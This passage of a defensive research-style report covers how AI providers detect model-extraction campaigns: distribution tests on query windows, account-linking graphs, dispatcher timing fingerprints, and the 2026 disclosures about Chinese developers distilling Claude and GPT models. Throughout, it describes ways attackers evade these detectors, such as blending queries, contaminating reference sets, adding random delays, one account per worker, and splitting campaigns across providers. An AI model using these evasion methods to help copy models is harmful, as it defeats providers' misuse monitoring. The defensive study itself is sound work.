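- Another wraps questions from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, in a fixed template. The normal queries were the same kind of questions without the template.
- A third picks text from a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers paired it with four collections of short texts, including film reviews and news stories.
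- The fourth uses either random words or Wikipedia sentences. The researchers tested both versions against four collections, which made eight pairs.

For each pair, they built 1,500-query windows of normal traffic, attack traffic and mixtures of the two. They ran everything three times with different random samples. They also adapted several older detectors to the same embeddings and windows, including PRADA, SEAT and two methods that score each query separately and then average the scores. The first of these two methods, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a query lies from the centre of normal traffic, adjusted for the usual spread in each direction. The second, DATE, trains a language model on normal text and uses it to score how unusual each new text is.

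| Detector | False positives | Detected at 5% attack traffic | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD was best at every level except 5%, where Mahalanobis distance caught more attacks but flagged one ordinary window in seven. The table does not show which would catch more attacks at 5% if both had the same false positive rate. A provider could raise the threshold for Mahalanobis distance until it flagged only 0.3% of ordinary windows, but it would then catch fewer attacks.

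The averages hide large differences between pairs. These four results for MMD come from windows with 5% and 10% attack traffic:

| Attack queries | Normal queries | Detected at 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions in a fixed template | Plain SQuAD questions | 100% | 100% |
| Random words | Yes-or-no questions | 90.7% | 100% |
| Generated medical questions | Medical questions from WildChat | 46.7% | 100% |
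| Wikipedia sentences | Yes-or-no questions | 4.0% | 51.3% |

A repeated template makes the attack queries resemble one another, so the detector finds them easily. The data-analyst prompts that Anthropic found in its own traffic repeat a pattern similarly. Wikipedia sentences are the hardest to detect because they are close in meaning to the subject matter of the legitimate questions. Only the medical pair includes real chatbot conversations, and its results at 5% had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three runs.

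### Why there were so few false alarms

A threshold at the 95th percentile should falsely flag about 5% of legitimate comparisons, so a rate of 0.3% looks surprisingly low. Averaging over reference batches probably explains it. The threshold comes from comparisons between single batches, which vary a lot by chance. The score for a new window is an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less and so rarely reaches the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used only one reference batch for each new window, the false positive rate was 5.3%, close to the expected 5%. With five batches, it was 0.3%, the same as with 20.

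The 0.3% rate is also based on only about six false alarms in 2,100 ordinary windows (14 pairs, three runs per pair and 50 windows per run). These windows are not independent, because the researchers drew them repeatedly from the same held-out queries and several pairs share a collection of normal queries. Even if the rate is right, a busy service judges so many windows that it could still raise many false alarms.

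A more serious limitation is that each ordinary window came from the same collection as its reference set, so a detector for film-review queries was never tested on a legitimate customer who asked about something else. Real customers differ much more, and MMD would also give a high score to an honest business with repetitive prompts, such as the retailer that summarises product reviews. The 0.3% therefore measures only how often chance sets off the detector, not how often an unusual but honest business would. A narrower reference set, drawn from the account's own past or from similar customers, would reduce this problem, though each choice has the weaknesses described earlier.

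### Why the older detectors failed on text

The adapted versions of PRADA and SEAT benefited from the common set-up. Liu and colleagues also ran both with their original rules, changing as little as possible, and the results were far worse. PRADA flagged 51.6% of the legitimate streams and 49.0% of the attack streams, so its alarms didn't help the provider distinguish between them. SEAT flagged 14.3% of legitimate accounts and 15.0% of attackers.

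PRADA assumes that the distances between ordinary queries follow a bell curve. Liu and colleagues conclude that this assumption is fragile for text queries. Customers return to the same subjects and reuse templates, so there is little reason for the distances between their prompts to follow any particular curve. Attackers also behave differently here, since they take their queries from existing text or generate new questions and don't need to alter earlier queries by a set amount.

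The early detectors look for queries that are too similar, but text extraction can also produce queries that are more varied than usual, perhaps because the attacker wants to cover as much ground as possible. When SEAT was adapted to text, a rule that flagged only too many similar pairs caught 64.3% of pure attack windows. A rule that flagged either too many or too few caught all of them, but raised the false positive rate from 7% to 13%. MMD can pick up either kind of change because it responds to any difference between the distributions.

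Single queries were weak evidence of copying. Liu and colleagues measured how often each method rated a random attack query as more abnormal than a random normal one. Guessing would score 50%, DATE scored 49.5% and Mahalanobis distance scored 70.1%. In the paper that introduced it, DATE had scored between 69.7% and 95.9% at recognising text on unfamiliar subjects. Extraction queries are mostly normal text and differ from ordinary queries in how they are distributed.

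### How large a window has to be

When two batches of queries come from the same distribution, the random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries in the window. The signal from a given share of attack traffic stays the same as the window grows. A window of 1,500 queries has about a fifteenth of the random variation of a window of 100.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on five of the pairs:

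| Share of attack traffic | Detected with 100-query windows | Detected with 1,500-query windows |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 93.6% |

The 74.4% is higher than the 59.0% in the main results because it comes from only these five pairs. False positives stayed between 0% and 1.2% at all window sizes. When attack queries made up at least a quarter of the traffic, the detector caught nearly all windows at every size tested, including windows of 100 queries.

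A provider could therefore use small windows for individual accounts and large ones for combined traffic. An account that does nothing but extraction should stand out after about a hundred queries, and waiting for 1,500 would only give the attacker more answers. A large window is useful when the attack is a small part of the traffic. The whole test took about 1.3 seconds per 1,500-query window, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

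However, even 5% is a very large share of a whole service. The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied received about 17 million requests a day, so a campaign of 100,000 queries a day would make up 0.6% of its traffic. The signal shrinks with the square of the attack's share, and the random variation shrinks with the size of the window, so the provider would need windows of roughly 100,000 queries to detect this campaign as well as Liu and colleagues detected 5%. The platform would receive that many in about nine minutes, but its ordinary traffic probably changes by more than 0.6% between morning and evening, and the detector would respond to those changes too. To detect such a campaign, a provider needs to separate the attackers' accounts from the rest, or at least link enough of them to raise the attack's share of a window.

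The provider can also lower the threshold. In the same five pairs, lowering it to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% attack traffic from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from 0% to 1.6%. The choice of embedding model affected the detection of faint attacks more than it affected false positives. Across five embedding models, detection at 5% attack traffic ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, while the false positive rate ranged from 0.3% to 1.7%. A provider can test several embedding models on its own traffic before choosing one, but it would need realistic attack queries to see which detects faint attacks best.

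### When the reference set contains the attack

To find out how much a contaminated reference set harms the detector, Liu and colleagues added attack queries to it and set the threshold again:

| Attack queries in the reference set | False positives | Detected at 5% attack traffic | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
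| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

(The first row differs a little from the main results because this test used only one random sample.)

These figures follow from the formula. If the window contains a share *ρ* of attack queries and the reference set contains a share *r*, the expected MMD² is (*ρ* − *r*)² times its value for a pure attack, so the detector responds to the gap between the two shares, whichever is larger. If both shares are 5%, there is no gap and the detector misses the attack. With the same reference set, a clean window has a gap of five percentage points. The detector flags it 62.7% of the time, about as often as it flags a window with 5% attack traffic when the reference set is clean (59.7%). The other cells also fit the formula, with detection rates of 57.4% and 62.6% for five-point gaps and 90.0% and 93.9% for ten-point gaps.

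A provider would soon notice if the detector flagged most of its legitimate traffic. A campaign that runs at a steady rate before and after the provider builds the reference set is more dangerous, because the detector can miss it. If attack queries make up 5% of the reference set and 5% of every later window, the gap is always zero and the detector raises no alarm. The provider might notice the campaign only when it stops, because the clean windows would then differ from the reference set.

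Even 1% contamination halves detection of the faintest attacks. Liu and colleagues recommend a trusted starting set, controlled updates and regular checks against recent traffic.

### Attackers who try to blend in

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and chose queries that looked more like normal traffic. They ran this test on one of the 14 pairs, in which the attacker copies a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

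| Attacker | Detected at 5% attack traffic | Detected at 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 100% | 76.4% |
| First adapted version | 70.0% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Second adapted version | 78.0% | 100% | 67.1% |

Blending in lowered detection only at 5%, and it reduced the attacker's accuracy by about nine percentage points. That is about a third of what the original attacker had gained over guessing, which gives about 50% on a task with two possible answers. The queries that reveal most about a model may be unusual ones, in which case the attacker has to choose between copying the model accurately and avoiding detection.

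One pair and two attackers are too few to show that this trade-off is general. Liu and colleagues expect that stronger attackers could match normal traffic more closely and keep more of the copy's quality. Earlier work by Juuti and colleagues offers some support for this, since it found that genuine pictures improved a copy more efficiently than synthetic ones. An attacker with plenty of genuine material may therefore get a better copy while sending queries that look more ordinary. Juuti and colleagues designed their detector in response to attackers who lacked such material, but almost every kind of text is now easy to obtain.

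### Limits that apply to every query detector

A better statistic than MMD could catch more attacks, but only up to a point. Consider any detector that sees the queries in a window and nothing else. Let *d* be the total variation distance between ordinary windows and attack windows, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of possible windows. The windows that the detector flags are one such set, so

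true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ *d*

If *d* is 0.1 and the provider accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of attack windows. If the attacker's queries have the same distribution as ordinary traffic, *d* is zero and every detector does no better than chance, however much computing power it uses.

A related limit applies to detectors that store past queries to catch a different kind of attacker, one who sends a model many variations of an input to find one it gets wrong. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper bounds on how many of these attacks a broad class of such detectors can catch at a given false positive rate.

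How close *d* comes to zero in practice depends on what the attacker wants to copy. An attacker copying a film-review classifier can send film reviews, as legitimate users do. Copying a language model's skill at one kind of difficult programming takes so many answers on one subject that the attacker cannot match typical customers as easily.

The bound also applies only to the data the detector uses. Liu and colleagues' detector uses the text of queries, but not their timing, the accounts that sent them or the model's answers. An attacker whose text looks ordinary may still be detectable if they send queries at a constant rate all night or pay for 200 accounts with the same card.

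## How are many accounts recognised as one campaign?

An attacker can divide a campaign among so many accounts that each stays within its own baseline. If 5,000 accounts share a million queries over 30 days, each sends about seven a day. That rate would not look unusual compared with the account's own history or with other customers.

The text of the queries reveals little when each account sends so few. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, describes a content monitor whose evidence against an account grows with the square root of the number of queries:

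*z* = *ε* × √*v*

Here *v* is the number of queries from the account, and *ε* measures how far an average query departs from normal use. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and the monitor raises an alarm when *z* reaches 4. An account can then send nearly 1,600 queries without triggering it, and the accounts in the example, with 200 each, score only 1.4. If the provider knew all 5,000 accounts belonged together, it could judge their million queries as one stream, which would score 100. The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together.

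### Linking accounts by what they share

A provider can treat accounts as points in a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them, and proceed in four steps:

1. It lists the traits of each account, such as its payment card, network addresses, client software, prompt templates and times of use.
2. It links any two accounts that share a trait.
3. It gives each link a weight that depends on how rare the shared trait is, and adds up the weights for each pair of accounts.
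4. It removes the weak links and looks for groups whose members still have many links to one another.

In one campaign, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It has built tools to detect such coordination but has not published how they work.

A rare shared trait is stronger evidence that two accounts have the same operator, because unrelated people often share common traits. If a share *f* of unrelated accounts has a trait, and an operator gives that trait to all of its accounts, then another account is 1/*f* times as likely to have the trait if the same operator controls it as if it is unrelated. The weight of the link is the logarithm of this ratio, so adding weights is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

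Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 20,000 of them use the network of a large university. Only ten accounts used a certain prompt template last month. Two accounts now send this template once a day, always within five seconds of each other. If they were unrelated and chose their times at random, they would send it that close together on about one day in 8,640.

| What two accounts share | Ratio | Weight (base-10 logarithm) |
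|---|---|---|
| The university network | 50 | 1.7 |
| The rare template | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| The time of sending, to within five seconds, on one day | 8,640 | 3.9 |

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a campaign controls 1,000 of the accounts, about 500,000 pairs belong together, or one in a million. The odds that two accounts on the university network belong to the same campaign are therefore only 1 to 20,000. With the template as the only evidence, the odds are 1 to 10. Adding one day's timing raises them to about 860 to 1.

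The calculation assumes that the traits are independent, but they often aren't. Accounts on the same university network probably also share a country, working hours and some software, so adding a weight for each would count much the same evidence several times. Matching timing is also weaker evidence if both accounts run scheduled programs, because many such programs start exactly on the hour.

A large campaign can make its own traits look common. If all 1,000 accounts in the campaign use the rare template and the provider estimates *f* from current traffic, the ratio falls from 100,000 to about 1,000. Estimating *f* from an earlier month avoids this if the campaign had not started by then.

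### Finding the groups

Social networks faced this problem before AI providers did, because people sell fake followers and likes in bulk. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which Facebook used on its own service and on Instagram. SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the network address the action came from or the page it promoted. Actions by two accounts match if they involve the same object and occur within a set time of each other, for example an hour.

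SynchroTrap then divides the number of matches by the total number of distinct actions, a measure called Jaccard similarity. If two accounts perform ten actions each and eight of them match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, then groups all accounts that are linked directly or through other accounts. It treats groups above a certain size as malicious.

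Comparing every pair of accounts would take too long on a service with hundreds of millions of daily users. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share an object, and it divides activity on the busiest objects into overlapping time windows. Processing a day of data took a few hours on 200 machines.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security team inspected a random sample of accounts from each of the five activities the system covered. It confirmed as malicious 99.0% of the sampled accounts caught for liking pages, 99.7% of those caught for following people on Instagram, and all of those caught through logins, photo uploads and app installations. These figures measure precision, so they don't show what share of malicious accounts the system missed.

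An attacker can try to avoid matches by spreading actions over time. Cao and colleagues derive an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one object without being grouped, and argue that this restricts even an attacker with unlimited accounts. But for a week divided into one-hour periods, their formula gives a limit of about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to offer any practical protection, though the true limit may be far lower.

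When groups form through chains of links, a single false link can also merge two unrelated groups. Khilar encountered this problem with a graph that linked two accounts if one often started a request just after the other finished. On a commercial platform, a few very large accounts finished a request every few milliseconds, so they appeared linked to everyone and merged unrelated accounts. A provider can look for such mergers by checking a group's density, the share of possible links that exist. If one false link joins two fully linked groups of 50 accounts, density falls from 100% in each group to about 50% in the combined group.

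CopyCatch, an earlier Facebook system, avoids chains by requiring each account to fit the pattern of the whole group. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group as at least *n* users who all liked the same *m* pages, with the likes for each page falling within one time window. In practice, each user has to match only a set proportion of the pages. The search starts from a randomly chosen like, finds other users who liked that page at about the same time, and checks what else they liked together. It then adjusts the pages and times to include more matching users, and repeats.

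The rule restricts the group much more tightly than a limit on each user could. Beutel and colleagues give an example with *n* = 20, *m* = 5 and a window of one week, in which an attacker with 1,000 accounts wants likes for 100 pages as soon as possible. If the attacker promotes one page after another with as many accounts as possible, all 1,000 accounts can like the first four pages, but from the fifth page on, only 19 can like each page within a week. The attacker gets 5,824 likes at once instead of 100,000. Nobody knows the best strategy against the rule, because finding it involves an unsolved problem in graph theory.

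Beutel and colleagues ran CopyCatch on up to 10.4 billion likes. They investigated 22 randomly chosen groups by hand and found that all of them were deceptive. With a sample this small, the share of groups flagged wrongly could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. The others used real people's accounts, mostly through malicious browser extensions, so many of the accounts in a genuine attack belonged to its victims.

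In a test on synthetic data, CopyCatch flagged no innocent users and found nearly all members of the larger attacks in one run, but it had difficulty with attacks that only just met the definition of a suspicious group.

Attackers can also add ordinary activity to hide what their accounts have in common. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, by Hooi, Shin and colleagues, presents FRAUDAR, an algorithm designed for this case. In a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links, FRAUDAR found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posts showing that they used follower-selling services.

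These results may not carry over to model extraction. A seller of fake likes has to direct many accounts to the same page, because the customer is paying for a high count. Someone copying a model needs each answer only once, so they can use the accounts to ask different questions at different times. The provider therefore has to rely more on what that person reuses across accounts for convenience, such as payment cards, templates and the program that runs the accounts.

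### Accounts that take turns

Khilar studied whether the program behind a campaign leaves traces in the timing of requests. The method uses only the account, the time each request arrives and the time its answer finishes. A campaign typically runs several workers, copies of a program that each send a request, wait for the whole answer and then send another. Code called a dispatcher decides which account each worker uses next.

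Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts. At most eight of the accounts are then busy at once, and when one falls idle, another soon becomes busy. The number of busy accounts therefore stays much steadier than it would for 40 independent customers. Khilar measures this with the ratio

*R* = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ)

where *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account *i*, *N* is the total for the group, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Independent accounts have an *R* of about 1. If the eight workers pick accounts at random and are each busy 80% of the time, *R* is about 0.2.

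A round-robin dispatcher, which goes through its list of accounts in a fixed order, leaves a clearer pattern. Accounts next to each other on the list tend to be active together, so activity moves round the list in order. The provider can recover that order from the correlations between accounts.

The method works best when the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts, for instance from their prompts. It then ranks all other active accounts by how well their timing fits the known ones. It can test whether an account is busy when the known accounts are idle, starts just after their answers end, or is busy at the same moments. To choose among these tests, the method treats each known account in turn as unknown and checks which test ranks it highest.

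Khilar tried this on a small language model with 703 accounts from simulated customers and campaigns. The known accounts made up 20% of each group. The ranking score below is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated account, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Precision is the share of group members among the top-ranked accounts when the provider takes as many accounts as the group contains.

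| How the dispatcher chooses an account | Ranking score | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.97 | 72% |
| At random, for a legitimate company | 1.00 | 100% |
| Each worker follows the list separately | 0.90 | 59% |
| The least busy account | 0.76 | 29% |
| One account for each long agent task | 0.5 | not reported |

Precision would be lower on a larger service, because more unrelated accounts would fit the pattern by chance. If 1% of unrelated accounts rank above a typical campaign account, that is about seven accounts out of 700 but 10,000 out of a million.

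Khilar also used three one-hour samples, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts, from the year of commercial traffic that Nixon and colleagues published. Nobody knows which of these accounts, if any, were copying models, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups to the real traffic. For four types of dispatcher, including one that chose at random, the ranking score within 20 minutes was between 0.94 and 1.00.

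A separate test checked whether the method could identify a group's type of dispatcher. The method gave the expected answer for 10 of the 11 groups in every sample. For at least two groups, the expected answer was that timing showed no coordination, so this result is not a true positive rate. The test flagged up to 4% of random groups of real accounts, a false positive rate that was highest among heavier users.

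Searching the whole service without known accounts to start from was much less successful. The search missed the simulated round-robin group in all three samples. It did find 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to one model. If a dispatcher had assigned the requests at random, these counts would have had a much wider range, with a standard deviation of about 14. A search that Khilar designed after seeing the first results found another group of 56 accounts with nearly equal counts. The record doesn't show who ran either group or whether they broke any rules.

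An attacker can avoid detection by giving each worker its own account. The workers then have the same timing as independent customers running automated jobs, so no timing test can tell them apart. The attacker loses almost no speed if the provider's limits on each account are loose. Under a strict limit, an attacker with only eight workers kept 55–61% of the speed of a round-robin dispatcher with 40 accounts, while one with 40 workers kept more than 80%. Avoiding detection therefore causes a large slowdown only for an attacker who can't run many workers at once.

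Random delays work against some tests but not others. Delays of up to two seconds cut the ranking score for a round-robin group from at least 0.91 to 0.69. But when Khilar tested the accounts as a group, the round-robin pattern was still detectable with delays of up to 30 seconds.

The provider can also run an experiment in which it delays the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second and checks whether requests on other accounts start later as a result. Because the provider chose the answers at random, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce such an effect. Khilar's simulated campaigns defeated this test too by adding random delays of two seconds.

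Khilar wrote all the simulated campaigns, and each real sample lasted only an hour. However, Khilar recorded 68 predictions before the experiments and reported the 16 that failed.

### Groups with an innocent explanation

Linked accounts have something in common, but it need not be extraction. The simplest case is a large organisation, where many people can share one network address. Cao and colleagues found a few addresses that each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day. Weighting links by rarity handles such addresses well, because links through them get little weight.

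Accounts can share a rare template and close timing without belonging to a campaign, as when 30 students paste their teacher's prompt into a model within the same minute. To tell the two cases apart, the provider can check whether the similarity lasts. The students will probably ask about different things after the lesson, while accounts in a campaign may do the same kind of work for weeks.

Popular open-source tools can make unrelated accounts look like one campaign. A coding agent, for example, may add the same long instructions to every user's requests. Once many customers have adopted the tool, these instructions are common and get a low weight, but in the week of its release they look like a rare template that is spreading quickly. Estimating rarity from last month's traffic helps detect large campaigns but makes this error more likely. The provider can install popular tools itself,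 record the text they add, and compare only the rest of each prompt.

Some legitimate customers coordinate their accounts in the same way as a campaign. In Khilar's tests, a company that spread its work over ten accounts looked exactly like a campaign with a random dispatcher. The commercial traffic also contained 16 accounts that each sent exactly 273 requests in an hour, at the same moments but each to a different model. They were probably part of a program that compares models. Billing records can explain such a group if one organisation openly owns all the accounts, but not if the accounts belong to different customers.

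Resellers are harder to judge because their accounts may share a payment card, a network and a dispatcher even though the people behind the requests have no connection. Anthropic reports that one proxy network, an intermediary that relays requests through many accounts and hides who sent them, mixed extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Linking those accounts identifies their operator correctly, but most of the users could still be innocent.

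The provider should therefore examine what a group of accounts asks for as well as how the accounts are linked. It can combine the group's queries into one traffic window and compare them with normal use, as Liu and colleagues' detector does. This may reveal extraction even if it makes up only a tenth of a reseller's traffic, but it could also flag a reseller whose customers are honest but have unusual needs.

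Innocent groups may also outnumber campaigns. If a search finds ten innocent groups for each campaign, only 9% of its alerts are correct. Khilar therefore recommends starting from accounts that already show signs of extraction and using timing to find the others. That gives the provider a reason to suspect the group, but any innocent customer among the starting accounts can lead the provider to suspect other innocent customers.

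### Campaigns across several providers

Proxy networks often buy access through several cloud platforms as well as directly from the model's developer, and may also use rival models. Each company then sees fewer accounts and can't link its accounts to those elsewhere. If an attacker splits 1,000 accounts equally among four companies that don't share data, each company sees 250 accounts, which form 31,125 pairs. Together the four can examine only about a quarter of the 499,500 pairs that all 1,000 accounts form.

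The remaining links may also be weaker, because a developer may not see the payment and network records of customers who buy through a cloud company. Using different types of account also weakens the links, because each type leaves different records. Anthropic found that mixing account types made one campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

A campaign spread across rival models is even harder to recognise, because no company has a reason to collect its competitors' customer records, and privacy rules may prevent it. An attacker could send mathematics problems to one model and programming tasks to another, so each provider sees a smaller, more ordinary-looking part of the work. In some investigations, Anthropic relied partly on other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

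## What have AI companies found in their own traffic?

In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed campaigns to copy their models. Anthropic and OpenAI attributed most of the campaigns against them to Chinese AI developers. Their figures show how thinly these campaigns spread requests across accounts, and therefore which campaigns could have been detected using a baseline of normal request volume.

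### The first disclosures

In February 2026 Google reported that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google called this theft of intellectual property and pointed to companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. It is hard to judge from the total alone how visible the campaign was, because a large business might send 100,000 requests in a day, and 1,000 accounts could send the same number over several months without any of them standing out.

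That same month, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to get round OpenAI's defences. OpenAI based the accusation partly on accounts it associated with DeepSeek's employees.

Anthropic gave far more detail on 23 February. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) to three Chinese developers that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

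| Developer | Exchanges | What it collected | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
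| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, but usage varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each, even if there were 999 of them. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaign lasted, but over three months, 3,400 exchanges would be fewer than 40 a day.

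The DeepSeek accounts were noticeable because their traffic was synchronised. Anthropic concluded from this that DeepSeek was balancing the load by spreading work over many accounts to get more done and to avoid detection.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which helped expose the campaign. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. A baseline for model choice could still detect a large group of supposedly unrelated accounts moving the same share of their work at the same time, even when the total number of requests stays the same.

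### Larger campaigns

Later disclosures involved many more exchanges. In an April memo quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, the White House alleged that Chinese campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In June Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, of distillation. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026), Anthropic alleged nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

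Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven China-based developers whose campaigns the company had disrupted since February. It gave totals for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
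| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The Alibaba total overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added. On an average day in those two weeks of July, DeepSeek sent more than five times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in its entire February disclosure. Part of that growth may be due to Anthropic getting better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic.

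The first of Alibaba's two main pools contained nearly 5,000 accounts. They used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. These precautions weaken the links between accounts that a provider would normally look for, because each account can have its own card number and a plausible home IP address.

The requests themselves were less varied. Anthropic found that Alibaba's software had added the same fixed text to each one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, extraction that used a repeated template was the easiest kind to detect. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Accounts that become busy just after a ban are therefore another possible signal, since they may belong to the same customer as the banned ones.

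The campaign had also been running since April at the latest, so it could have contaminated any reference set drawn from that summer's traffic.

### Other people's conversations

Some developers collected answers to questions they hadn't written. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of these exchanges to train its models.

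DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Xiaomi, an electronics company that also develops AI models, saved users' sessions with its own models and replayed them to Claude afterwards, without passing Claude's answers on to the users. Most of this traffic began just as a free trial of one of Xiaomi's models was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect material.

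Relayed requests will be hard to detect from query text alone, because real people wrote them for their own purposes and may have asked about the same things as Claude's customers. The client software may also look ordinary, since some of the requests started in common coding tools.

The variety of people behind an account might be more revealing. Xiaomi's requests contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. An account with data from so many unrelated people probably belongs to an intermediary. But an honest company that built an app on Claude would look much the same, so the provider would still have to find out who owns the account.

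Extraction can also happen without any suspicious queries. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. The users asked ordinary questions, and the copying took place later, outside Anthropic's view. A traffic baseline would detect nothing here, except perhaps the intermediary that resold access.

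Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up its own intermediary through a shell company that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers from this selection that the service exists to harvest exchanges with those models. The inference is plausible but not conclusive. A reseller in China might leave out Chinese models because its customers can buy them directly.

### Four requests per user

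The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September was much smaller and even more thinly spread. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to obtain hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and that the provider doesn't show to users. Several of the developers in Anthropic's disclosures also wanted hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training because it can contain information that the final answer omits.

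The activity began at a low level on 1 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. That is about four requests per user over two days. OpenAI then identified a cluster of more than 15,000 users with similar prompts, and it had stopped the whole operation by 28 July.

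News reports differ on how the cluster reached that size. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) says the number of suspicious users climbed to 15,000 by 28 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* says OpenAI discovered the larger number through further investigation. The campaign may therefore have almost quadrupled in a few days, or the first search may have missed nearly three-quarters of the accounts.

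Either way, similar prompts connected the users, since none of them sent enough to attract attention alone. A provider could keep a baseline for how often each type of prompt appears across the whole service. A type that was rare until July and then appeared 8,000 times a day would stand out, but only if the provider's categories already separated it from other prompts.

OpenAI described the requests as "not necessarily successful" and did not publish a success rate. It was also unsure whether all the operators were connected. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested a related weakness in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. Some of the earliest requests might therefore have come from researchers rather than from anyone copying a model, but nothing published so far confirms this or rules it out.

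On 20 November OpenAI explained its methods in more general terms. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI checks each request and answer for attempts to extract reasoning. It also combines signals from requests and accounts to find coordinated campaigns, then acts against the whole network of accounts. The pace of this weekly enforcement rose markedly over the summer.

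Better protection at the first level can make detection at the second level easier. In an internal test with automated attackers, OpenAI found that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs about two requests per success against GPT-6 Astra and 500 against GPT-6.2 Astra. The extra requests make a campaign much harder to hide.

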